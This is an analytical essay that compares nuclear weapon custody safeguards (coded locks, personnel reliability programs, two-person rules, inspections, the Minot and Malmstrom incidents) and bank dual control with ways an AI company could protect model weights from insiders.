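**Warheads are few, and custodians can count them.** A warhead that disables itself after too many wrong codes is a serious obstacle because the thief has only one. Someone who steals an encrypted model file can make a thousand copies and experiment on each, so a self-destruct mechanism in the file would not stop them. Recovery would also be harder to confirm, because an AI company that seized a thief's laptop could not know whether other stolen copies existed. Changing the encryption key would protect the copies still in the company's data centers, but not one already stolen in decrypted form.

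**The design is secret.** Besides restricting information about use control, the United States put false markings on some early PALs to mislead anyone without the manual. AI companies can't match this, since they protect weights largely with commercial hardware and widely documented software that many of their engineers understand. This probably matters less than the other differences. A well-designed lock keeps its essential secret in the code, so that studying the device doesn't reveal how to open it, and good encryption works on the same principle. The United States was confident enough in its designs to offer PAL technology to the Soviet Union in 1971. (The Soviets declined, preferring "people watching people who watched still other people".)

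**Someone other than the custodian holds the code.** An AI company could meet this condition, because it depends more on organization than on physics. The company could give the decryption keys to a group that has no access to the stored weights and doesn't report to the people who do, or split each key so that no single employee could reconstruct it. The chief executive would remain a problem, because he or she would have authority over both groups. Only a key holder outside the company, or one whom the chief executive could not overrule or dismiss, would be separate from the custodians in the way a higher headquarters is from a guard at an airfield.

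Even this is harder for a company because it needs its key far more often. Nuclear commanders have never had to send a wartime unlock code, so they can treat any release as exceptional. A company's servers need the decryption key whenever they load the model, which may be many times a day, and no human key holder could examine every request. The company would have to let software release the key automatically to approved machines. An engineer who controls one of those machines could then obtain the decrypted weights without holding the key, and would be little more restrained than a Minuteman crew before 1977.

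## Personnel reliability programs and the vetting of insiders

A two-person rule offers little protection if both people want to misuse the weapon, and a coded lock doesn't stop someone who has the code. Nuclear custodians therefore also vet the people they rely on. The US Department of Defense has done this since the early 1960s through a personnel reliability program (PRP). Officials screen people before giving them nuclear duties, keep evaluating them afterward, and can suspend or remove them from those duties.

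### One technician's path through the program

When a technician is about to join a unit that replaces warhead components, the unit first has to classify the job. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), the manual that governs the program, generally treats a position as critical if it combines access to a weapon with the technical knowledge to misuse it. The technician's position is critical, as are those of pilots, missile crews and the teams that handle PAL codes. Guards and crane operators, who have access but not the knowledge, hold controlled positions. The unit's clerks and cooks need no certification.

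Critical positions require eligibility for a Top Secret clearance, and controlled positions require it for a Secret clearance. For both, the background investigation should normally be less than five years old, and investigators repeat it every five years.

The technician needs more than a clearance to qualify. A certifying official also reads the technician's personnel file and conducts a personal interview, which must be separate from any routine briefing for newcomers. A medical authority, usually a doctor, reviews the technician's health records and alone decides which medical facts bear on reliability. The certifying official then weighs those facts with the file and interview and decides whether to certify the technician.

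The manual lists warning signs, such as gambling debts, unexplained wealth and a pattern of breaking rules, along with facts that might excuse them. But the decision is still an "overall common sense judgment", which can be hard for anyone else to check. GAO's *Nuclear Personnel Reliability Program* (1992), a review by the auditing agency of the US Congress, describes a site where auditors read 54 personnel files. Six of them showed drug use before military service, in one case 20 to 30 uses of marijuana. The files didn't record why the certifying officials had considered the drug use acceptable.

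Once the technician starts work, the certifying official must observe the technician's behavior frequently and consistently. The technician has to report any personal problem that might affect reliability, and colleagues in the program have to report any they notice. The technician also agrees to let officials see off-duty records, including police and credit reports.

If the technician starts taking a medicine that impairs concentration, others may recommend a suspension from nuclear duties, but only the certifying official can order one. The suspension lasts up to three months at first and can be extended to a year. The official doesn't always learn the full reason. If a sexual assault victim has reported the assault confidentially, the medical authority can advise a suspension without revealing what happened.

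Permanent removal, or decertification, requires two officials. The certifying official decides that the technician no longer meets the standards and has 15 working days to explain why in writing. A more senior reviewing official then examines the case, may ask the technician for an explanation, and has another 15 working days to announce a decision. If the reviewing official agrees, the technician loses the position and the decertification goes on their permanent record.

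Either official can later request reinstatement if the original problem no longer exists, but only the head of the military department or other defense component can grant it. Someone removed for an alcohol disorder must first complete intensive treatment, a year of strict aftercare and a psychological evaluation. The whole initial screening then starts again.

The certifying official also has to be certified, and the reviewing official does that. The reviewing official, however, usually doesn't need certification.

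### The Energy Department's program

The Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program (HRP) covers, among others, the people who build and dismantle nuclear weapons. Its rules are in part 712 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Establishment of and Procedures for the Human Reliability Program*, and they apply to contractors as well as federal employees. The program grew partly out of one that the department set up in 1989 for workers with access to nuclear material.

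The HRP has stricter mental health requirements than the military program, which requires a mental health consultation only in some cases. According to the Department of Energy's *What Is the HRP?*, each candidate takes a psychological test and has a semi-structured interview. They repeat the interview at each recertification and the test every third year.

The HRP also involves more people in the decision. A management official makes a recommendation based on the supervisor's review, the medical assessment, and the drug and alcohol tests. The department conducts a separate personnel security review before its certifying official decides. A worker who loses certification can ask for a hearing before the department's Office of Hearings and Appeals, which is outside the worker's management. ClearanceJobs, a news site for people with security clearances, reported that the office handled 96 personnel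 security cases in fiscal year 2017, some of them from the HRP. The military technician gets only a review by a more senior official in the same program.

### Whom the program removes

*Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (Abrams, 1991) compiles the Pentagon's annual reports on the PRP from 1975 to 1990. The table gives every third year.

| Year | People in the program | Decertified | Share |
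|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1981 | 109,025 | 5,235 | 4.8% |
| 1984 | 103,832 | 3,766 | 3.6% |
| 1987 | 94,321 | 2,524 | 2.7% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

The program shrank as the United States reduced its stockpile, closed storage sites and replaced some guards with sensors. Abrams attributes the drop in the decertification rate mainly to the drug testing and "zero tolerance" policy the military introduced in 1981.

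| Reason for decertification, 1975–1990 | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 19,863 | 30% |
| Aberrant behavior (mental, physical or character traits) | 13,413 | 20% |
| Court-martial, serious conviction or contempt for the law | 10,660 | 16% |
| Poor attitude or lack of motivation (1978–1989 only) | 10,132 | 15% |
| Alcohol abuse | 6,919 | 10% |
| Negligence | 5,146 | 8% |

These add up to 66,133, as do the yearly figures, although Abrams prints a total of 66,503.

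The grounds for removal don't include separate categories for espionage or sabotage. The program mostly removed people who might make a dangerous mistake or behave erratically, and a disciplined spy with a clean record would not have stood out on any of these grounds.

The 1990 figure doesn't justify Abrams's conclusion that at least 1,900 unstable people were working with nuclear weapons at any one time. Many of those removed were negligent or unmotivated rather than unstable, and the number of people officials catch in a year is weak evidence of how many they miss.

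The Bangor submarine base in Washington State, where about 1,000 people were in the program, provides better evidence of what personnel reliability programs miss. In January 1989 an 18-year-old Marine shot himself while on guard duty. He had talked about suicide for weeks, but his colleagues told investigators that he was always "joking around". A year later a technician who helped operate a submarine's missiles killed three people and then himself. His peers had known that he drank heavily, carried an unauthorized handgun and talked about being able to kill, but none of this had reached the officials responsible for his certification.

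A senior Pentagon official told GAO that supervisors rarely learned of problems through reports from peers. The rules at the time didn't require such reports. They do now, but people may still fail to recognize a joke as a warning or be reluctant to inform on a friend. Sometimes there may be nothing to report. When another Bangor missile technician murdered an elderly couple in 1989, the Navy reviewed his records and reportedly found no fault in the screening.

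### Burden and stigma

In 2014, after incidents that included exam cheating by missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base, the secretary of defense ordered two reviews of the nuclear forces. According to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), the reviews found that the personnel reliability programs had become too complex and too burdensome to administer, and that frequent, intrusive inspections had left units more concerned with preparing for inspectors than with whether their people were reliable. Some units that needed many certified people turned away 40 to 50 percent of those assigned to them. Each rejection could leave a post empty for another 60 to 90 days.

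The department responded by reducing its guidance to nine essential elements of reliability. The Air Force moved some of the paperwork to a central office and began judging the reliability of its security forces by its standards for carrying firearms instead of the PRP. Simplification remained a goal a decade later in the Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024), although the manual still requires every certified service member to take an annual drug test.

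Officially, losing certification is not a punishment, and people are encouraged to take themselves off duty when they are under strain. But a decertification stays on their record, and colleagues may think less of someone who is suspended. Someone who is starting to drink too much might reasonably decide it is safer to say nothing. This stigma makes the program less effective, because officials depend heavily on what people tell them.

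### Why a good screen mostly flags innocent people

Malicious insiders are presumably much rarer than people who drink too much, and this makes them much harder to screen for. Assume, purely for illustration, that one person in 10,000 is malicious, and that a screen flags 90 percent of malicious people and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else. No real screen is known to be this accurate. Among 10,000 people, the screen would on average flag:

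- 1 × 0.90 = 0.9 malicious people;
- 9,999 × 0.01 ≈ 100 innocent people.

The screen would flag about 101 people, of whom slightly under 1 percent (0.9 ÷ 100.9) would be malicious. An employer who dismissed everyone flagged would lose about 110 innocent people for each malicious one.

The same screen would work far better for a common problem. If 5 percent of the 10,000 had a drinking problem, it would flag 450 of them and 95 others, so 83 percent of the flags would be correct. This may partly explain why drugs, alcohol and misconduct feature so prominently in the PRP's statistics.

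Screening for malice can still be worthwhile. At the assumed base rate, a company of 2,000 people has an 18 percent chance of including at least one malicious person. Removing everyone flagged would reduce this to about 2 percent, but about 20 innocent people would also lose access. That may be acceptable if they lose it only for a few weeks while someone investigates, but not if they lose their careers.

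A second check on the people flagged would also help. If it were as accurate as the first and made independent errors, about 45 percent of those who failed both would be malicious. Real checks are unlikely to make fully independent errors, since someone who lies convincingly on a form can probably lie convincingly in an interview too.

Even when screening doesn't identify a malicious person, it can also reveal debts or secrets that someone else might exploit, and it may discourage some people from applying.

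Passing vetting doesn't justify leaving a person alone with the asset. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* lists several people who had authorized access to highly classified information, including Harold Martin, a contractor who took secret files home, and Ana Montes, an intelligence analyst who spied for Cuba.

 Montes's access, as *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026) notes, extended to the identities of US covert agents.

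### Sensitivity levels for an AI company

An AI company could vet its staff in a similar way. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft written for the SL5 Task Force, includes a scheme for doing so. The task force is a nonprofit effort that includes security staff from frontier AI companies. SL5, or Security Level 5, means protection that could plausibly stop the highest-priority operations of the world's most capable states. Current best practice at AI companies falls short of it, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

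The company would assign every position one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 to SenL-5, and review the assignments each year. Everyone would fill in a "Private SF-86", modeled on the long questionnaire that the US government uses for security clearances. The demands then increase with access:

- **SenL-1 and SenL-2** start with ordinary corporate access. Staff sign a confidentiality agreement and acknowledge monitoring, which consists of periodic criminal-record checks and account audits.
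- **SenL-3** staff must also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs.
- **SenL-4** adds verified interviews with the employee and with references. Staff give notice of travel and acknowledge that some actions need a second person's authorization.
- **SenL-5** is for the custodians of model weights. The company closely monitors what they do on restricted systems, and they accept some restrictions even after they leave.

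The company would rescreen people every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, much more often than the military, which conducts investigations every five years. But a military certifying official has to watch people's behavior between investigations. A manager whose staff work partly from home and who has no say over their access may notice much less.

The levels depend on a position's access to the most sensitive models and to critical security systems. For this to work, a company would have to count the power to have access granted as a form of access, which would put the chief executive at the highest level.

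Thiergart and colleagues doubt that even SenL-5 vetting would be enough. A company can use only sources lawfully open to private employers, and a foreign intelligence service can prepare an agent to pass such checks. They suggest that companies may need government help through classified contracts, information sharing or new legislation. Government vetting would give a company better information, but it would also give the government influence over who may work on the most powerful models.

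### What the law allows

Military officials have powers that a private employer lacks. They can obtain a service member's relevant health information without consent, although civilians and contractors must authorize the release of theirs. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, a US company generally can't ask medical questions before making a job offer. It can ask current employees about their health only when the questions are job-related and consistent with business necessity. An annual psychological evaluation for everyone who can query an internal model would be hard to defend under that standard, though one for the few people with custody of model weights might be easier.

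The Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private employers from requiring or requesting lie detector tests, with narrow exceptions. This restriction matters less than it may seem, because the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) requires random polygraph examinations only for people in designated nuclear command and control positions, and polygraph screening for rare malice has the same base-rate problem as any other test.

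State privacy law complicates monitoring. Thiergart and colleagues leave open how much monitoring is feasible in California, which regulates background reports and gives employees rights over their personal data, and in Illinois, which restricts the collection of fingerprints and face scans. California also voids most agreements not to join a competitor, so a SenL-5 custodian there could probably leave for a rival, though not with the company's secrets.

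Nationality raises another difficulty. Abrams reports that by 1991 the PRP accepted only US citizens and nationals. AI companies recruit researchers worldwide and have offices in several countries, and US law restricts discrimination by citizenship and national origin. The task force has not yet decided what would count as equivalent screening for people whose records are abroad.

### Could a company use vetting against dissenters?

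Anyone with the power to declare an employee unreliable could use it to get rid of a critic. The PRP's rules offer little protection against this. Candidates must have "a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty", and a poor attitude is among the warning signs. Someone must be decertified if the certifying official loses confidence in their reliability, and the manual doesn't specify what evidence the official needs.

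Such a broad ground lets officials act before a crime is committed. The submarine technician at Bangor drank, boasted and frightened people, and an official who had heard about it should have been able to act. But the same ground would cover an engineer who keeps telling colleagues that the company's safety testing is inadequate.

Outsiders can find it hard to tell a firing for security reasons from a reprisal. Suppose an AI company fires a safety researcher for sharing sensitive information with an outside organization that evaluates its models. The company says the researcher broke its rules and that it would have fired anyone else for the same conduct.

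The researcher replies that talking to the evaluator was part of the job and that the company is punishing criticism of its safety work. Whichever account is correct, colleagues who hear about the dismissal may become more reluctant to disagree openly.

Both accounts could be partly true. Researchers can break a legitimate rule while raising a legitimate concern, and a company can enforce such a rule more strictly against its critics. Outsiders usually can't see the evidence that would settle the matter.

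The PRP's procedure would have separated the decision to remove the employee's access from the judgment of their conduct, which a dismissal combines. A company that suspects a leak can suspend access the same day to protect the information and take longer to decide whether the suspicion is justified. It would then have to give written reasons specific enough for the employee to answer. In a case like this one, the reasons would need to identify the information and the rule, and explain why the rule applied to someone whose work involved talking to an outside evaluator.

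A second official would review those reasons, but in the PRP that official belongs to the same organization. The Energy Department's hearings are a better model for a company whose managers may be the target of the criticism. An independent certifying official could examine evidence that neither side can publish and check whether the company had tolerated the same conduct from less critical employees. The official would need a fixed term and protection from dismissal by the chief executive. It would also help to drop "loss of confidence" as a sufficient ground and to write down in advance which communications with evaluators and regulators are permitted.

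Even then, the official would control only access. Most US employees work at will, so a company that failed to have a critic's access withdrawn could still dismiss the critic for almost any other reason, unless the employment contract forbade it.

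## Why two safeguards can fail together

Vetting makes it less likely that any one person will misuse a weapon, and a second person is supposed to catch whoever the vetting misses. If each of two safeguards fails once in a thousand times, both will fail together once in a million times only if they are independent, meaning that the failure of one doesn't make the failure of the other more likely. Nuclear engineers treat independence as a formal requirement. Two of the best-known recent lapses in US nuclear custody show how easily safeguards lose it in practice.

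### The rule for accidents

The Department of Energy's August 2026 order on weapon surety covers all planned work on nuclear explosives at its sites. The order requires a positive measure to interrupt each credible chain of events that could end in an unintended nuclear detonation or a violent reaction of the conventional explosive. It also requires a second, independent measure that interrupts the chain if the first fails. Work that lacks the second measure needs the approval of the under secretary for nuclear security, who must be satisfied that it is safe by other means.

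Suppose a technician could drop a heavy tool onto exposed explosive. A tether would stop the tool from falling, and a rigid cover would protect the explosive if the tether broke. The department prefers the first measure to act as early in the chain of events as practical and the second as late as possible, probably because measures that are far apart are less likely to fail for the same reason. Measures that work only in combination count as one, as with an alarm and the guard who responds to it.

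The department also ranks the kinds of measure:

1. Remove the hazard, unless that is impossible or impractical.
2. If the hazard has to stay, use engineered barriers, preferably passive ones that work without anyone or anything having to act.
3. Use procedures where engineering can't do the job.

The two-person rule is a procedure, so it is the least preferred kind of safeguard. An AI company that followed the same order of preference would first ask whether each copy of the model weights needs to exist. It would then encrypt the copies it needs, and rely on a colleague's approval only for the risks that remained.

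New and refurbished weapons must also meet numerical limits. Before a weapon receives the signals that enable it to arm, the probability of a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed one in a billion per weapon lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million per accident. If the conventional explosive goes off at a single point, the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT must be no more than one in a million. The Department of Defense tolerates more risk between launch and the final arming signal, when the limit for a warhead is one in 10,000.

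Nobody could test enough weapons to observe a failure rate of one in a billion. Engineers have to infer it from the failure rates of separate safety devices. They can multiply those rates only if the devices fail independently.

### Why a deliberate insider has no number

These limits apply to accidents. Two independent measures must interrupt chains of events that begin with a mishap or with an unauthorized act that involves no malice. For malevolent acts, the Department of Energy requires positive measures but publishes no probability that they must achieve. It instead specifies, in a classified attachment, how long a weapon's use controls must delay someone.

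As Stevens argued, the probability of deliberate misuse depends on who is trying. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, writes that safety engineers protect against random hazards and human error, while security engineers face intelligent people who may think of an attack that the designers missed. Lightning is no more likely to strike when the lightning rod is out for repair, but an insider who knows a safeguard's repair schedule can wait until it is out of service. Two safeguards that are independent against lightning may therefore not be independent against an insider.

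Security planners specify an adversary that the defenses must defeat, instead of a probability of failure. At US nuclear sites, this is called the "design basis threat", and it sets the number of attackers and their capabilities. Weapons facilities have to plan for a larger attack than commercial power plants do, and mock attackers test the defenses. An AI company could write a similar specification for insiders, such as one engineer with administrator access and six months to prepare, and then hire someone to attempt the attack under those conditions.

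### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

Invented figures can't say how likely an insider attack is, but they can show how much depends on independence. Assume that each person has a probability of 0.001 of being corruptible. If two people are independent, the probability that both are corruptible is:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

Now assume that 5 percent of the cases in which someone is corruptible come from a cause that affects both people. They might resent the same manager, for example, or believe the same false story about why the act is justified. The calculation then has two parts:

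- shared cause: 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005;
- separate causes: (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0000009.

Together these come to about 5 in 100,000, roughly fifty times the original figure. Almost all of the risk now comes from the shared cause.

A third person would barely help if the shared cause affects all three. The chance that all three are corruptible would be one in a billion if they were fully independent, but with the shared cause it stays at about 5 in 100,000. Reducing shared cases from 5 percent to 1 percent would cut the risk for a pair to about 1 in 100,000. A second approver from a different team, with a different manager, may therefore be worth more than a third approver from the same team.

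### Minot: four checks and one mistaken belief

On August 30, 2007, a B-52 bomber flew from Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota to Barksdale in Louisiana with six nuclear-armed cruise missiles under one wing. The crews who handled them thought the missiles carried no warheads. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reconstructed what went wrong in its *Report on the Unauthorized Movement of Nuclear Weapons* (2008).

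Minot was sending old cruise missiles to Barksdale after removing their warheads. They traveled in sets of six, each set on a pylon that fits under a wing. Two sets were due to fly, and staff at Minot decided to replace one with a set whose parts would expire sooner. They changed the movement plan, but the crews' daily work documents still listed the original set, and nobody had removed its warheads.

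Four groups should then have noticed:

1. The breakout crew, which opens the storage building, should have verified every weapon inside before any other work began. This takes about 45 minutes. The crew didn't do it properly and missed the warheads.
2. The convoy crew should have verified the payload before hitching up the trailer. Instead, hitching began while the first check was still under way, a shortcut that had become routine.
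3. The crew chief should have verified the payload before accepting the missiles at the aircraft, but did not.
4. The aircrew should have checked every missile on both pylons. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Nuclear Wake-Up Call*, an officer inspected only one pylon, which happened to be the one with the unarmed missiles.

The missiles then sat on the ramp at Barksdale for nine hours before a convoy crew there followed the procedure and found the warheads.

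The four checks were far from independent, because the crews expected unarmed missiles and each could assume that an earlier group had looked. Some crews told the Defense Science Board that they didn't take the word "verify" on their checklists to require a physical check. If the checks had been independent and each had missed a warhead one time in 100, all four would have failed together once in 100 million times.

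Other safeguards had weakened over the years. Crews had once marked unarmed missiles with placards on several sides and orange cones around the pylon, but by 2007 Minot used a single sheet of paper. Each group that took over the weapons had also once signed for them by serial number. The Air Force had dropped this practice for bomber weapons but kept it for the warheads of land-based missiles.

The Barksdale crew had no better information than the others, as far as the public account shows, but it looked at the missiles themselves, and a direct check doesn't carry over mistakes from the paperwork.

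The board recommended bringing back the signatures and serial numbers. It also recommended storing nuclear weapons and non-nuclear missiles in separate buildings, which would remove the hazard of confusing them rather than add another check for it.

A year earlier, the Air Force had mistakenly shipped missile components to Taiwan. The Task Force on Nuclear Weapons Management's *Phase I Report*, commissioned by the secretary of defense in 2008, says that investigations of the two incidents revealed a serious erosion of expertise, resources and discipline. Such erosion is also a shared cause of failure, because it weakens every check in the organization at once.

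### Choosing who approves

Nobody at Minot meant any harm. Someone who does can make two safeguards fail together by choosing the second person.

Suppose that an employee wants to misuse a system and needs one colleague's approval. Forty-nine colleagues are able to give it, and each is 1 percent likely to comply. They need not be corrupt, since a colleague who approves requests without reading them is just as useful. If the system picks the approver at random, the employee succeeds 1 percent of the time. If the employee can choose, and knows the colleagues well enough to tell who would comply, the request succeeds whenever at least one of them would:

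1 − 0.99⁴⁹ ≈ 0.39, or 39 percent.

Random assignment loses most of its value if the employee can cancel a request and resubmit it until the system assigns a compliant colleague. The system would have to keep the same approver for a repeated request, or flag repeated cancellations.

The 39 percent figure is also correct only if asking carries no risk. If the employee has to approach people one at a time without knowing who will comply, and each person who refuses has a 50 percent chance of reporting the approach, each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and a 49.5 percent chance of exposure. The employee then succeeds before being caught only about 2 percent of the time (0.01 ÷ 0.505). If only 10 percent of those who refuse report it, this rises to about 9 percent. So a workplace can get much of the benefit of random assignment, but only if people actually report improper requests.

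### Malmstrom: colleagues who kept quiet

In January 2014 the Air Force announced that missile launch officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been cheating on their monthly proficiency tests. Officers had been sending each other answers by cell phone, possibly since November 2011. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014), four officers were at the center of the cheating, and one message contained a photograph of a classified answer.

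The passing score was 90 percent, but commanders wanted 100 and sometimes used the scores to decide promotions. Lowther (2015), who served on the investigating team, writes in *A year later* that people cheated to get perfect scores, not to pass, because a lower score could damage their careers.

Investigators substantiated misconduct by 79 officers. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* gives the breakdown:

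| What the officer did | Officers |
|---|---|
| Sent and received answers | 28 |
| Sent answers only | 4 |
| Asked for answers and got them | 9 |
| Received test information | 30 |
| Asked for answers without getting them | 3 |
| Knew about the cheating and didn't report it | 5 |

Investigators, not colleagues, exposed the cheating. They came across it while searching officers' phones in a drug inquiry, and their report said it might otherwise have stayed hidden, according to Newstalk KGVO's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*. Deborah Lee James, then secretary of the Air Force, said that things could have been very different "if one person had spoken up".

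An officer who reported a colleague would have gone against a culture that the officers' own superiors encouraged, in which a young officer could see sharing test answers as loyalty. Investigators found that leaders demanded high scores "while tacitly condoning" acts that "take care of" weaker crew members, according to the Washington Examiner's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*.

The wing had roughly 200 missile officers, so about 40 percent of them were among the 79. If the Air Force had paired officers at random, about 15 percent of the wing's two-person crews would have had both members from that group. The personnel reliability program relies on colleagues to report each other's lapses, and many of these colleagues had lapses of their own to hide. Cheating on a test is much less serious than turning a key without orders, though, and the Air Force said that the weapons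 were never at risk.

It is hard to know whether the problem was confined to Malmstrom. The Air Force asked every missile crew member whether they knew of any cheating and found none at the other bases. Reporters at the Air Force briefing were skeptical, because officers would have had to incriminate themselves or their friends. Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, who commanded the missile and bomber forces, replied that investigators would have followed a lead to another base if they had found one.

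### Can more people make security worse?

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US officials rushed to put more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could backfire. He described three ways redundancy, meaning extra components or people doing the same job, can reduce security.

The first is a common-mode error, in which one fault disables everything. A second engine keeps an aircraft flying if the first one stops, but it could also catch fire and destroy the plane. Similarly, each added guard might be working for the attackers. Sagan's second mechanism is social shirking, in which people put in less effort when they think someone else will do the job. The crews at Minot, for example, could assume that another group had checked. The last is overcompensation, in which people who feel well protected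 start taking greater risks.

Guards sometimes steal from the facilities they protect. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* cites a database of thefts by insiders at guarded non-nuclear facilities, in which guards were responsible for 41 percent. That figure leaves out the thefts that guards prevented, so it doesn't show that adding guards increases theft.

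Bunn agreed that guards affect one another's performance, and added that hiring in a hurry can lead to weaker background checks. But he objected that Sagan had no data on how strong these effects are. In Sagan's illustration of shirking, a lone guard is 75 percent effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn showed that the conclusion changes if each additional guard instead lowers it by a fixed proportion. The table shows the chance that at least one guard does the job, assuming that, apart from this effect, the guards succeed or fail independently.

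| Guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard | Each loses 15% per added guard | Each loses 5% per added guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Even on Sagan's assumption, two guards do better than one. A second person would make matters worse only if shirking cut each person's effectiveness from 75 percent to below 50 percent. That could happen if both treat the check as a formality, but the drop would be much larger than any in the table. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether adding a third person or more helps.

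Bunn also pointed out that a very small guard force may have too few people to apply a two-person rule to its own critical tasks. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers could be disastrous, while one among 20 guards would matter much less.

Other critics questioned whether guards are redundant in the engineering sense. George Apostolakis, an expert on risk analysis, doubted it because a single guard, unlike a spare engine, can't necessarily do the whole job. Yellman (2006) argued in *Redundancy in Designs* that Sagan had overemphasized the pitfalls of redundancy. He separated failures where one component brings down another from those where something external disables both. The distinction is useful because the remedies differ. Keeping two approvers apart helps if one might talk the other into approving something, but not if an intruder has taken over the system they both use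 to approve.

*How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) tests Sagan's three mechanisms in a computer simulation. Common-mode error made security fall as the guard force grew, and shirking made that worse. Overcompensation didn't cause a decline by itself but left the system more vulnerable to a common-mode error. The simulation can't show how often this happens, because it assumes that more guards mean more infiltrators while the capacity to supervise guards stays the same, which wouldn't be true of an organization that expanded supervision along with its guard force.

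Sagan later said his exchange with Bunn made them both realize how little good empirical work existed on insider threats, according to a transcript of *Insider Threats* (2017), a CISAC event at Stanford. They then produced a book about real cases.

### What inspectors missed

Inspection is supposed to catch the kind of gradual decline that occurred at Minot. Under the Department of Defense manual, the people, procedures, equipment, software, facilities and organizations involved in a nuclear weapon operation must all be certified beforehand. A unit has to pass a technical inspection to be certified, and the military services must repeat the inspection at least every 24 months unless a senior Pentagon official grants a waiver. Inspectors check areas including the unit's management, technical work, equipment, storage, security and personnel reliability program.

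A significant change to procedures, equipment, software or facilities requires a new certification before anyone uses it with a weapon. This requirement would matter more to an AI company than the interval between certifications, because the company may change its software every day, and a past inspection is weak evidence about a system that engineers have since rebuilt.

At the time of the Minot incident, Air Force units had a surety inspection every 18 months, and inspectors regularly examined all four of the stages at which crews missed the warheads. Yet in their reports, no inspector questioned the informal change in how crews handed over bomber weapons, according to the Defense Science Board's *Nuclear Weapons Inspections for the Strategic Nuclear Forces* (2008). The Air Force did not formally train inspectors or set formal qualifications for joining an inspection team. Separate inspections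 of readiness for war had also become less demanding, and sometimes required a unit to prepare only one aircraft.

Between September 2007 and April 2008, in the months after the flight, inspectors should have been at their most alert, yet 20 of 21 inspections ended in a satisfactory rating. The Defense Science Board considered that result hard to believe. A separate team from the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, a Pentagon body outside the military services, took part in these inspections and judged five of the units unsatisfactory. Its findings didn't affect the ratings, because only the service's own team could decide them.

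The outside inspectors were more objective, but inspecting the same unit at the same time as the service's teams had done little to improve those teams. The board recommended that the outside inspectors assess the service's teams instead of the unit and send their findings to senior officials. The current manual gives the agency a similar role, overseeing inspections at selected units.

More inspections were not always better. Kristensen reported in *Defense Science Board* that by 2011 the board was recommending fewer inspections of bomber and missile units. Many current and former officers told Lowther that tighter inspections, imposed without the extra people and money the missile force needed, had helped motivate the cheating at Malmstrom. The inspections and tests were meant to reveal weaknesses, but officers who feared the consequences of any mistake had good reason to hide them.

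After the scandal, the Air Force switched the monthly test from scores to pass or fail. It later replaced the test with an extra session in a launch simulator, where crews could make mistakes without being taken off duty.

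## Dual control in banks and corporate finance

Nuclear custodians can put two skilled people on every job partly because they do relatively few jobs. Banks, by contrast, have to control employees who move money all day. They use dual control, which requires two people to complete a transaction or open a store of valuables, and segregation of duties, which divides a process so that no one person can start, approve, record and reconcile the same transaction.

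In some ways a bank is a closer precedent for an AI company than a missile base is. Most banks are private firms that compete for customers and staff. The money they guard exists mainly as entries in computer systems and is in constant use. SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions, carries 44 million messages a day among 11,000 members, according to *Lessons Learned From the Bangladesh Bank Heist*, an article from ISACA, a professional body for information systems auditors. Any check on payments has to be quick and cheap enough to repeat on that scale.

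### One payment from entry to reconciliation

Suppose that a company owes a supplier $2 million. Before anyone can pay, the supplier's bank details have to be in the company's system. One employee enters them and another confirms them, ideally by calling the supplier on a phone number the company already had. The payment then goes through four steps:

1. The maker, an accounts clerk, enters the payee, account number and amount from the invoice. The system holds the payment.
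2. The checker compares the entry with the invoice, the original order and the record that the goods arrived. If something is wrong, the checker sends the payment back. A checker who corrected it personally would become its maker, and nobody would have checked the correction.
3. The releaser, a manager with authority over payments of this size, sends the instruction to the bank.
4. The next day, someone who can't make payments reconciles the accounts, which means comparing the bank's statement with the company's own records and investigating any difference.

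| People the company keeps apart | What this makes harder |
|---|---|
| Whoever adds suppliers and whoever pays them | Paying a supplier that doesn't exist |
| Maker and checker | Inflating the amount, or sending the money to the maker's own account |
| Checker and releaser | Two junior colleagues agreeing to steal a large sum |
| Everyone who handles payments and whoever reconciles | Hiding a theft by altering the records |

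Approval works better for payments than for work on a weapon or a server, because the software normally sends the same instruction that the checker approved. This prevents a maker from getting approval for $2,000 and then sending $2 million.

Companies also save effort by requiring more approvals only for larger payments. For example, one employee might be able to pay up to $10,000 alone, while payments up to $1 million need two people and anything larger needs a senior manager as well. An employee could evade these limits by splitting a theft of $90,000 into ten payments of $9,000, so a well-designed system also limits the total that one person can send in a day or to one payee.

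### The rules that require it

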